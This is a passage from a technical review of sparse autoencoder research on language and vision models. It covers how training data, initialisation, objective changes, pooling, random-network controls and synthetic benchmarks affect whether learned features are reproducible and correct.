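In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fixed the total number of activations shown to the autoencoder, varied how many were distinct, and measured reconstruction. With a total of 1.28 billion on Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed 20 million distinct activations, each shown 64 times, to come within 0.005 of the best explained variance. A dictionary of about 128,000 latents needed 160 million, each shown eight times. At this budget, doubling the dictionary roughly doubled the number of distinct activations it needed.

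So repeated data can largely replace new data for reconstruction, once the data is varied enough. Koriagin and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't match features between runs, so their results don't show whether repetition also makes features reproducible.

### When more data leads to the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a smaller sample should give the same dictionary. Let $\bar D_1$ be the decoder columns, scaled to length one, after training on all $N$ activations, and $\bar D_q$ the columns after training on a random fraction $q$ of them. The distance between the dictionaries is

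$$d_D = \min_P \lVert \bar D_q - \bar D_1 P \rVert_F,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns. The distance is zero when the two dictionaries contain the same directions. As $N$ grows, this distance and the corresponding one for the encoder both approach zero, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, preprocessing and sparsity rule.
2. The average loss on each sample converges to the expected loss over the whole distribution of activations.
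3. Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All solutions with the lowest expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and clearly different directions give a clearly higher loss.

In the proof, the first two conditions give both samples the same expected loss. The third brings both runs close to the minimum of that loss, and the fourth ensures that only one set of features reaches the minimum. But the theorem keeps $q$ fixed while $N$ grows without limit, so even a 1% sample does too. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether 5 million or 50 million activations are enough.

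The fourth condition is identifiability, which more data can't provide. Two dictionaries can have the same expected loss even though they divide the same plane into different directions, as in the earlier example with three latents each. More data makes the estimate of that loss more accurate, but the expected losses are still equal, so which dictionary a run learns still depends on the starting weights. This may partly explain why the unstable share on GPT-2 levelled off even after very long training.

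Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise define identifiability in the limit of infinite data. Their definition requires independent runs to produce the same dictionary and the same latent activations, up to order and sign. They prove that learning the same dictionary doesn't guarantee the same activations. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that reconstructs the data to a given accuracy, there is another equally accurate encoder that activates different latents on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn identical directions but detect different features in the same sentence.

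### The choice of text

All of the autoencoders in the data-budget study were trained on the same collection of web text. Changing the collection may alter the features more than changing the seed does. The evidence comes from *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, an informal study on the forum LessWrong that compares TopK autoencoders with 12,288 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

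About 55% of features had a match when the seed changed, compared with only 6% to 29% when the training text changed, even though the runs on different text appear to have used the same seed. The three lowest figures all involve TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, which is unsurprising because an autoencoder can't learn a feature for legal citations from text that has none. But autoencoders trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, matched on only 29% of features.

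The study covers one small model, and most of its comparisons use a single pair of runs. It also uses nearest-neighbour matching, so the percentages are somewhat inflated. Changing the text isn't always harmful, since L1 autoencoders in the earlier end-to-end study on GPT-2 still learned similar features when both the seed and the sample of training text changed. The type of text may matter much more than the particular passages used.

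Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling for choosing which activations to keep from the same stream of text. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, which favours unusually long vectors. On Gemma at 5 million tokens, it raised the average vector length by 29% and lowered loss recovered for the BatchTopK dictionary in the first table from 0.979 to 0.951.

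Diverse selection gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but sparsity may explain some of the advantage. The same BatchTopK dictionary had 51 active latents per token after diverse selection and 80 after random selection. Sparser dictionaries scored higher among the L1 references on Gemma with 16,384 latents, where the score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 as the number of active latents fell from about 1,290 to 84. A fair test would compare the two selection methods at equal sparsity.

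### What a small budget is good for

A dictionary of 16,384 latents often needs only 25 to 50 million activations for comparing designs by reconstruction or finding a latent that identifies a common concept. Larger dictionaries need more. In an example from Koriagin and colleagues with about 16,000 latents, using less data shrinks the stored activations from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. Intervention results vary so much between configurations that a researcher would have to test the particular dictionary however much data it was trained on.

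The savings in running the subject model are less certain. Ghosh and colleagues kept 1% of the activations from a stream of 500 million tokens, so the model still had to process the whole stream. At 1,024 tokens per passage, their sample came from about 490,000 passages. Running Gemma on only 5 million tokens would produce the same number of activations, but they would come from about 4,900 passages and be far less varied.

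A dictionary trained on few tokens is a poor basis for claims about individual latents. Someone who labels its features after 5 million tokens can't expect the labels to carry over to a longer run, and even at 500 million tokens they need a second run with a different seed to check which features recur.

Rare concepts need more data. If activations were independent, a concept present in a fraction $p$ of them would be missing from a sample of $U$ with probability $(1-p)^U$. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have about a 61% chance of being absent from 5 million activations, but less than a 1% chance with 50 million. Training repeatedly on the smaller sample can't add a concept it lacks. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the loss. When Goodfire trained autoencoders at lower numerical precision, sparse probing and RAVEL scores barely fell, but reconstruction got worse on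 rare tokens with unusually large activations.

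## Archetypal autoencoders and other attempts to make runs agree

Training on more data doesn't favor one dictionary over another when both have the same expected loss, so several groups have changed the autoencoder or its objective instead. An L1 penalty may already make runs agree more on GPT-2, but with poorer reconstruction or a less sparse code. To judge any such method, we need to know whether the runs started from different weights, whether reconstruction got worse, and whether the runs agree only because the method limits what they can learn.

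### Decoder directions built from data points

The archetypal autoencoder came from research on image models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 with four seeds and matched the latents one to one between runs. The average cosine similarity of matched latents was 0.54. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that about half the concepts return in a new run, though an average alone can't show this.

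Fel and colleagues attribute the instability to the lack of constraints on the decoder. In an ordinary SAE, a decoder column can point anywhere in activation space, including directions in which no real activations lie. To fix this, they borrow from archetypal analysis, a 1994 statistical method that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples, and require each decoder column to be a weighted average of activation vectors from the data.

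Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, so they first sorted the vectors into 32,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The centre of each cluster, called a centroid, is the average of the vectors in it. If $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the centroids, the decoder column of latent $i$ is

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_{ij}\,c_j + r_i, \qquad s_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} s_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert r_i \rVert_2 \le \delta.$$

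The shares $s_{ij}$ make the first part a weighted average of the centroids. The possible averages fill the centroids' convex hull, the region inside a skin stretched tightly around them. Centroids lie inside the cloud of data, so their averages can't reach its outermost points. The correction $r_i$ therefore lets each column move up to a distance $\delta$ from its average. Training adjusts the shares and corrections but leaves the centroids fixed. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay the same, so the method works with TopK, JumpReLU and other types of SAE.

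With 2,000 latents on DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder, which includes a correction, was far more stable than a TopK autoencoder and reconstructed almost as well. The stability score is essentially PW-MCC.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
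| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Two variants of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older form of dictionary learning, were as stable as the archetypal autoencoder but explained much less of the variance.

Archetypal autoencoders also did better on two tests of whether a dictionary contains the directions it should. The first compares the dictionary with the weight vectors that an image classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 latents on the image model ConvNeXt, the average similarity of the best match was 0.17 for TopK and up to 0.56 for archetypal dictionaries. For the second test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from 9 to 20 possible ones, and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, TopK autoencoders scored 81% and archetypal ones about 95%. The TopK score is poor,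 because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects.

The mathematical argument for stability is weaker. Fel and colleagues prove that if two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, archetypal dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $n$ latents and no correction satisfy

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{n}\,\min\big(\lVert A \rVert_F, \lVert A' \rVert_F\big).$$

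When two runs use the same data, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the right side becomes $2\sqrt{n}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$. This bound does not usefully limit how much seeds can disagree. No column in the hull is longer than the longest activation vector, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy the bound, even if they have no direction in common.

The hull also excludes less than it seems to. If the activations are centred, so that their average is zero, thousands of centroids surround the origin, and for any direction, some weighted average of them points that way. That average may be very short, but a large feature activation can make up for this. The constraint can still affect which dictionary training finds, but it doesn't single one out.

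### Runs that begin with the same decoder

In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung offered a simpler explanation for the high stability. In the published code, latent $i$ starts with its whole share on centroid $i$ and no correction, so its decoder column is exactly $c_i$. Every run uses the same centroids and therefore starts with the same decoder. The seed still changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the batches, but these affect the decoder only through training. The TopK autoencoders in the comparison did not start with a shared decoder.

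Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training, and they stabilise if their dictionaries start out different and become more alike during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because even untrained autoencoders would be perfectly stable if they shared a decoder.

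A shared initialization can still be useful, for example when a lab retrains a dictionary and wants latent 500 to keep its meaning so that old labels remain valid. But the resulting agreement between runs is not evidence that the features belong to the subject model.

Brzozowski and Chung tested for stabilisation by tracking the distance between pairs of runs throughout training, where distance is 1 minus the mean maximum cosine similarity. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the residual stream at layer 6 of Pythia 160M, with $k = 20$ and 50 million tokens.

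With the usual shared start, the archetypal runs stayed at a distance of zero throughout. When the shares and corrections started at random values, the distance fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK runs, also started at random, ended at about 0.17, so the constraint slowed stabilisation in this test. By a rough estimate, two random dictionaries of this size are 0.87 apart. The ordinary runs ended about four-fifths below that distance, and the archetypal runs about three-fifths below it.

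Some of that slowness could come from the random start instead of the constraint. A randomly weighted average of several thousand centroids usually lies close to the centre of the data, which is a poor starting point for a decoder column. Each run could instead get its own centroids from k-means on a different sample of the data, which would test the method with starts that are both different and sensible.

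### Removing the constraint

Brzozowski and Chung also ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. They based these on the archetypal group's released example code. One setting used DINOv2 activations from a single class of images (rabbits), and the other used layer 6 of Pythia 160M on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The distances below come from one-to-one matching, and lower values mean closer agreement.

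| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, started from the centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows count as one result because they describe the same computation implemented in different code. Removing the hull constraint and the limit on the correction leaves an ordinary TopK autoencoder whose decoder starts at the centroids.

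Removing the constraint but keeping the shared start brought the runs closer together, reducing the distance between them from 0.243 to 0.068 on DINOv2 and from 0.170 to 0.112 on Pythia. The shared start was enough to make an ordinary TopK autoencoder more stable than the archetypal one, which suggests that the constraint wasn't what kept the archetypal runs together.

The constraint also made reconstruction worse. On Pythia, the archetypal autoencoder left 24% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6% for the TopK autoencoder with a random start. Fel and colleagues had found that the constraint barely worsened reconstruction in their much larger runs on DINOv2, but Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal autoencoders on text.

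The archetypal runs on Pythia ended 0.170 apart in the ablation but stayed at zero in the earlier test. The two experiments differed in training text, length of training and distance measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the shared start evidently keeps runs closer together in some training set-ups than in others.

These experiments are small. Each distance comes from two runs of 20 epochs with the example code's default settings. Fel and colleagues trained on about 1.3 million images for 50 epochs, and the ranking might change at that scale. Still, the ablations show that the original comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. They don't address the better scores on the classifier and collage tests, and Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about benefits other than stability.

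### Why uncentred activations look more alike

Besides the shared start, an average activation $\mu$ far from the origin could produce a high stability score. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, so if $\mu$ is far away, all the centroids lie in roughly the same direction and have high cosine similarity, even if they differ from $\mu$ in unrelated ways.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Write two decoder columns as $\mu + u$ and $\mu + v$, where $u$ and $v$ have equal length and are perpendicular to $\mu$. Their similarity is

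$$\cos(\mu + u,\ \mu + v) = b + (1 - b)\cos(u, v), \qquad b = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

For unrelated deviations, $\cos(u, v)$ is about zero, so the similarity is about $b$. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average similarity between centroids of 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2. After they centred the activations, these averages fell to 0.002 and −0.001. With $b = 0.362$, two columns whose deviations have a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.68, and a deviation similarity of 0.53 would pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

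Archetypal autoencoders are especially exposed to this error because their decoder columns start as centroids. In an ordinary SAE, the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ can account for the average activation, so the columns don't have to contain it.

Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which includes subtracting the mean and would prevent the error. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published figures may have come from different code, but anyone who runs the public version without centring the activations will get inflated scores. The ablations used centred activations, so they don't have this problem.

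### Tying each encoder row to its decoder column

The two critics of the archetypal autoencoder propose a competing remedy in *Aligned Training*. They require the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1.

The simplest case shows where this number comes from. Suppose an activation vector is exactly $t\,d_i$, a multiple of one decoder column, and only latent $i$ is active. Ignoring biases, the latent's activation is $t\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$, where $w_i$ is its encoder row, and the reconstruction is

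$$\hat{x} = t\,(w_i \cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

This equals the input only if $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, the inner product is close to 1 for many latents but close to zero for another large group. On a small Pythia model, latents with a higher inner product tended to have a closer match in a larger dictionary (correlation of 0.65).

To enforce the constraint, the method trains a free vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

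$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i.$$

The second term moves the row along the decoder column until the inner product is exactly 1. This needs no extra loss term or tuning parameter and adds little computation. A training run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

*Aligned Training* reports closer agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B, for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with $k = 20$. The runs have different random starts and the advantage appears early in training, so this is evidence of stabilisation. The paper plots the result without stating values, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies.

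Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since dead latents lower the average similarity. Comparing only live latents would show how much.

Making runs agree doesn't seem to worsen reconstruction here. Aligned autoencoders reconstructed better than ordinary ones on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and still did so on Gemma when training was extended to 500 million tokens. Weight tying, an older and stricter method that makes each encoder row identical to its decoder column, also reduces the number of dead latents but harms reconstruction. Results were mixed on one benchmark, which tests the removal of spurious correlations. Ordinary autoencoders did slightly better on it for Gemma when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token.

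The constraint fixes one inner product per latent, which removes only one of the 2,304 degrees of freedom in an encoder row for Gemma 2 2B. It therefore can't resolve every ambiguity. In the earlier example, where two runs divide a plane into different sets of three latents, both sets satisfy the constraint if each encoder row equals its decoder column and has length one.

### Penalising large weights

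A more familiar way to narrow the choice of solutions is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add such a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F^2\right).$$

If training keeps every decoder column at length one, the decoder term is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. This was the case in the main experiment, which used TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M.

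Across three seeds, the penalty raised the share of features that pass Paulo and Belrose's test from less than 2% to about 35% of live latents. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if the cosine similarity between its encoder row and decoder column is above 0.1, which isn't the same as checking whether it still activates.

Those percentages are of very different totals, because the penalty caused about 90% of the latents to collapse. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of the 16,384 were still alive. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest.

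The comparison also started from an unusually unstable baseline. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7. In the smaller dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained on the same model at $k = 64$, about 64% of latents recurred in both other runs. Even with the penalty, only about half of the surviving latents had a decoder match. The penalty may have partly repaired a poor training set-up, and it could have a smaller effect on a well-trained baseline.

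Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They left this comparison for future work. It would be informative because smaller dictionaries were more consistent between runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

Rare features are probably among the first to disappear. The penalty shrinks an encoder row at every training step, but the reconstruction loss strengthens it only on tokens where the latent is active. A latent for a very rare concept may not activate often enough to offset this shrinkage. If so, the runs agree more partly because they no longer learn latents for the concepts on which they would differ.

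The surviving features seemed somewhat better for steering, which means adding a decoder column to the subject model's activations to change its output. Among latents with a valid explanation, a language model judged 13.0% of attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But all 300 latents sampled from the ordinary dictionary had a valid explanation, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised dictionary. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

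### Other changes to the objective

The unstable features in the GPT-2 autoencoders contributed little to reconstruction, which suggests that some of them point in directions where the activations vary only slightly. The usual squared error gives such directions little weight. Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving them more. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ as the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, they replaced the squared error by

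$$e^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,e, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the ordinary squared error, and raising it puts more weight on directions with little variation. Higher values could reduce the share of unstable features, but they substantially lowered explained variance. Some loss is unavoidable because training minimises a different error from the ordinary squared error used to calculate explained variance.

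Two other methods change the training objective. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in order and trains ever larger groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this makes features more consistent. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) proposes mutual feature regularisation, which trains two or more autoencoders in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. This at least doubles the training compute, and the reward means that agreement between the autoencoders can't serve as an independent check.

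### Pooling features from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried combining dictionaries after training, without changing the objective. They went through the decoder columns of several GPT-2 runs in order and added a column to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every column in the pool was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature recurred across the runs. They used the 16,384 features most likely to recur as the starting dictionary of a new autoencoder, which they trained for about another 2 million tokens.

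The pool can contain more recurring features than any single run. If a feature has a 60% chance of appearing in each run, the chance that ten runs all miss it is about one in 10,000 ($0.4^{10}$). The new dictionary can therefore replace one run's unstable features with more reproducible ones from other runs.

After the short final training, the pooled dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs produced most of this gain. A dictionary built from the features least likely to recur did worse than an autoencoder trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

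Benchmark results were mixed, and the differences were small. The score for finding a single latent that identifies a concept rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for automated explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores fell on two tests that intervene on latents, from 0.269 to 0.258 for spurious correlation removal and from 0.107 to 0.090 for targeted probe perturbation.

The final training partly undid the selection for stable features. In one example, every chosen feature began with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some fell below that during training. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. The drop also suggests that longer training might make the dictionary less stable again.

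Most of the compute goes to the source runs. Ten runs take ten times the compute of one, while the final training adds about 0.2% of a single billion-token run. For someone who has already trained many seeds to measure stability, the pooled dictionary takes very little extra compute. For a suite that covers every layer of a model, pooling would multiply the largest part of the compute. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) also combines autoencoders with different random starts, but its simplest method keeps all their latents, including duplicates.

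Pooling also restricts the dictionary, because it drops features that only one run found, including any that represent rare but real concepts. Its rule for removing duplicates rejects any direction within about 46 degrees of one already in the pool, even if the two come from the same run and respond to different things. This could remove useful features from crowded regions, where Lim and colleagues found that features on Pythia were most likely to recur.

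The source runs start from different points, so a feature's recurrence among them is evidence of stabilisation. But pooling selects such features without making training more consistent. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs, finish training each one, and match their features against each other.

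## Random networks and synthetic data: tests where the answer is known

Two runs may find exactly the same features and both be wrong, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Researchers have tried two substitutes. One is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a measure that scores these SAEs highly can't be detecting learned concepts. The other is to build artificial data from features they chose themselves.

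### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used $k = 32$, an expansion factor of 64 and 100 million tokens. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

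- the weights Pythia had before any training, which EleutherAI published;
- Gaussian noise in place of every weight, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same noise, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the output matrix left in place.

A control experiment used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

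Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and took a "fuzzing" test. It was given passages with some tokens marked and had to use the explanation to classify whether those tokens really activate the latent. The scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The trained and random models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. On the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues got similar results on the two models where they trained the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

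### Why the text alone can be enough

An explanation score measures only how well a description predicts where a latent activates in text. If the subject model's activations preserve which word is present, a latent can respond to that word. The description "the word 'trainers'" will then score well whether or not the model has learned anything about trainers.

A random transformer can preserve this information because every occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

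$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

Only the directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find the sparse code $z$. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a random two-layer network with a nonlinearity seemed to keep this structure and perhaps made it sparser. They do not determine how much each effect contributes in a random transformer.

Many of the latents they list from random models respond to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Fest". They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't grow. The trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. So SAEs do find something more in a trained model, although the average score doesn't show it.

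Dictionary size may explain why the random versions caught up on larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With an expansion factor of 64, the SAEs had 32,768 latents on the smallest model, too few to give every token its own, and 262,144 on the largest, which was more than enough.

The score is also a poor guide to dictionary quality. On Pythia 1B, an SAE with an expansion factor of 2 and $k = 4$ reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its explanations scored about as well.

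### Seeds disagree on a random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues used the same kind of control to test agreement between seeds. They call it a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. They repeated their SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights and counted how many features recurred. On the trained GPT-2, a large share of features stayed stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. With random weights, the stable share was much smaller and most features were unstable, although explanation scores could still be high.

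The two measures differ because an explanation score judges one latent at a time, so any direction that picks out a recognisable set of words can score well. A direction recurs across runs only if the activations and the training objective favour it over the alternatives, whatever the starting weights. In a random GPT-2, the activations may have little sparse structure beyond the identity of the token, and an SAE with 64 active latents could reconstruct them in many equally good ways. Each run would then learn a different set of latents, most of them easy to describe.

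However, this may not test for learning itself. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, too few to give each token its own. With a much larger dictionary, several runs might learn the same single-token latents, and a random network would then look stable too. Repeating the control with 131,072 latents would show whether this happens.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

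Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the subject model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept its random decoder fixed throughout training. Another kept its random encoder fixed and learned only the decoder and activation thresholds. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could change, but each column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

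The soft-frozen version came closest to ordinary training. Its average explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, and it did as well or better on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be changed without changing the others. With JumpReLU, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary training.

However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a column to turn by about 37 degrees, so a column that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore a dictionary trained under a constraint, and its good scores are weak evidence about random directions.

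The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. With a frozen decoder, explained variance for JumpReLU fell to 58%, and the RAVEL score for BatchTopK fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents had an explanation score above 0.7. In sparse probing, however, the best single latent identified a concept with an accuracy of 0.70 at 225 active latents, both in the ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder and in the one with a frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

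### Sixteen thousand known features

In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, released a benchmark of artificial activations that is much larger than the synthetic models Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues had used. It has 16,384 features, each with its own nearly random direction in 768 dimensions. Building one example takes three steps:

1. A random draw determines which features are active. The most common feature has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, with weak correlations between features.
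2. Rules remove some of the active features. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together.
3. Each remaining feature gets a random strength, and the example is the sum of their directions plus a constant.

On average, 34 features are active. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, to imitate the likely shortage of latents in SAEs for language models. Even a perfect SAE of this size could give at most a quarter of the features their own latent.

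Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with five seeds at each sparsity level. They compared the decoder columns with the true directions using the PW-MCC formula, and used F1 to measure how well each latent detects its closest true feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored close to each other and below Matryoshka.

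Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one after another instead of in a single pass, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and feature recovery got worse. The autoencoders apparently used the overlap between directions to reduce the error. L1 autoencoders did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper trees but matched the true directions best when the strength of each feature varied a lot.

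Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So the activations contain enough information to detect these features much more accurately than any of the SAEs did, at least when the correct labels are available.

### The ranking depends on the data

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time, and got a very different ranking. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity.

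| Type | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three types that recovered almost none of them still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were more common than others, all four types explained about 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

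Matryoshka autoencoders may do better on SynthSAEBench because their nested dictionaries suit data with parent and child features, which the simpler data lack. Features in the simpler data also lie closer together. The average feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is, by a rough estimate, 0.36 in the simpler data, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK may not carry over to language models either. On GPT-2, the two types were almost identical in reconstruction and stability. The published SynthSAEBench comparison leaves out plain TopK, so it can't resolve the question.

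### Too few active latents give the wrong features

In synthetic data, researchers also know how many features are active, so they can test what happens when an SAE has the wrong sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used 50 features with perpendicular directions and an average of 11 features active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. One with 18 still learned many of them, but in one with 5, every latent mixed several features.

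The mixing happens because it reduces the error. A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how. Take the inputs that contain feature A, and suppose a share $q$ of them also contain feature B. The two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent's direction is tilted from A towards B by an angle $\theta$, and its activation is the best possible for each input, the average squared error is

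$$(1-q)\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent points exactly along A, but the slope of the error there is $-2q$, so a small tilt towards B always lowers the error. If B is present half the time, the best tilt is about 32 degrees, which cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.19.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result. When an SAE has too few active latents, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it. In their experiment with 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88, so comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would favor the incorrect one.

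Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

Comparing seeds may not reveal this problem. In the example above, every run that minimises the error finds the same tilt, so the runs would agree on a wrong direction. TopK autoencoders on both GPT-2 and Pythia agreed most at the lowest $k$ tested, so a researcher who chose the $k$ with the closest agreement could end up with too few active latents, and with latents that mix features in the same way in every run.

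Correcting the sparsity later in training doesn't fully repair the damage from starting with too few active latents. Runs that began with 2 and moved gradually to the correct 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while runs that began with 20 learned the right ones. The mixtures seem to be a local optimum that is hard to leave.

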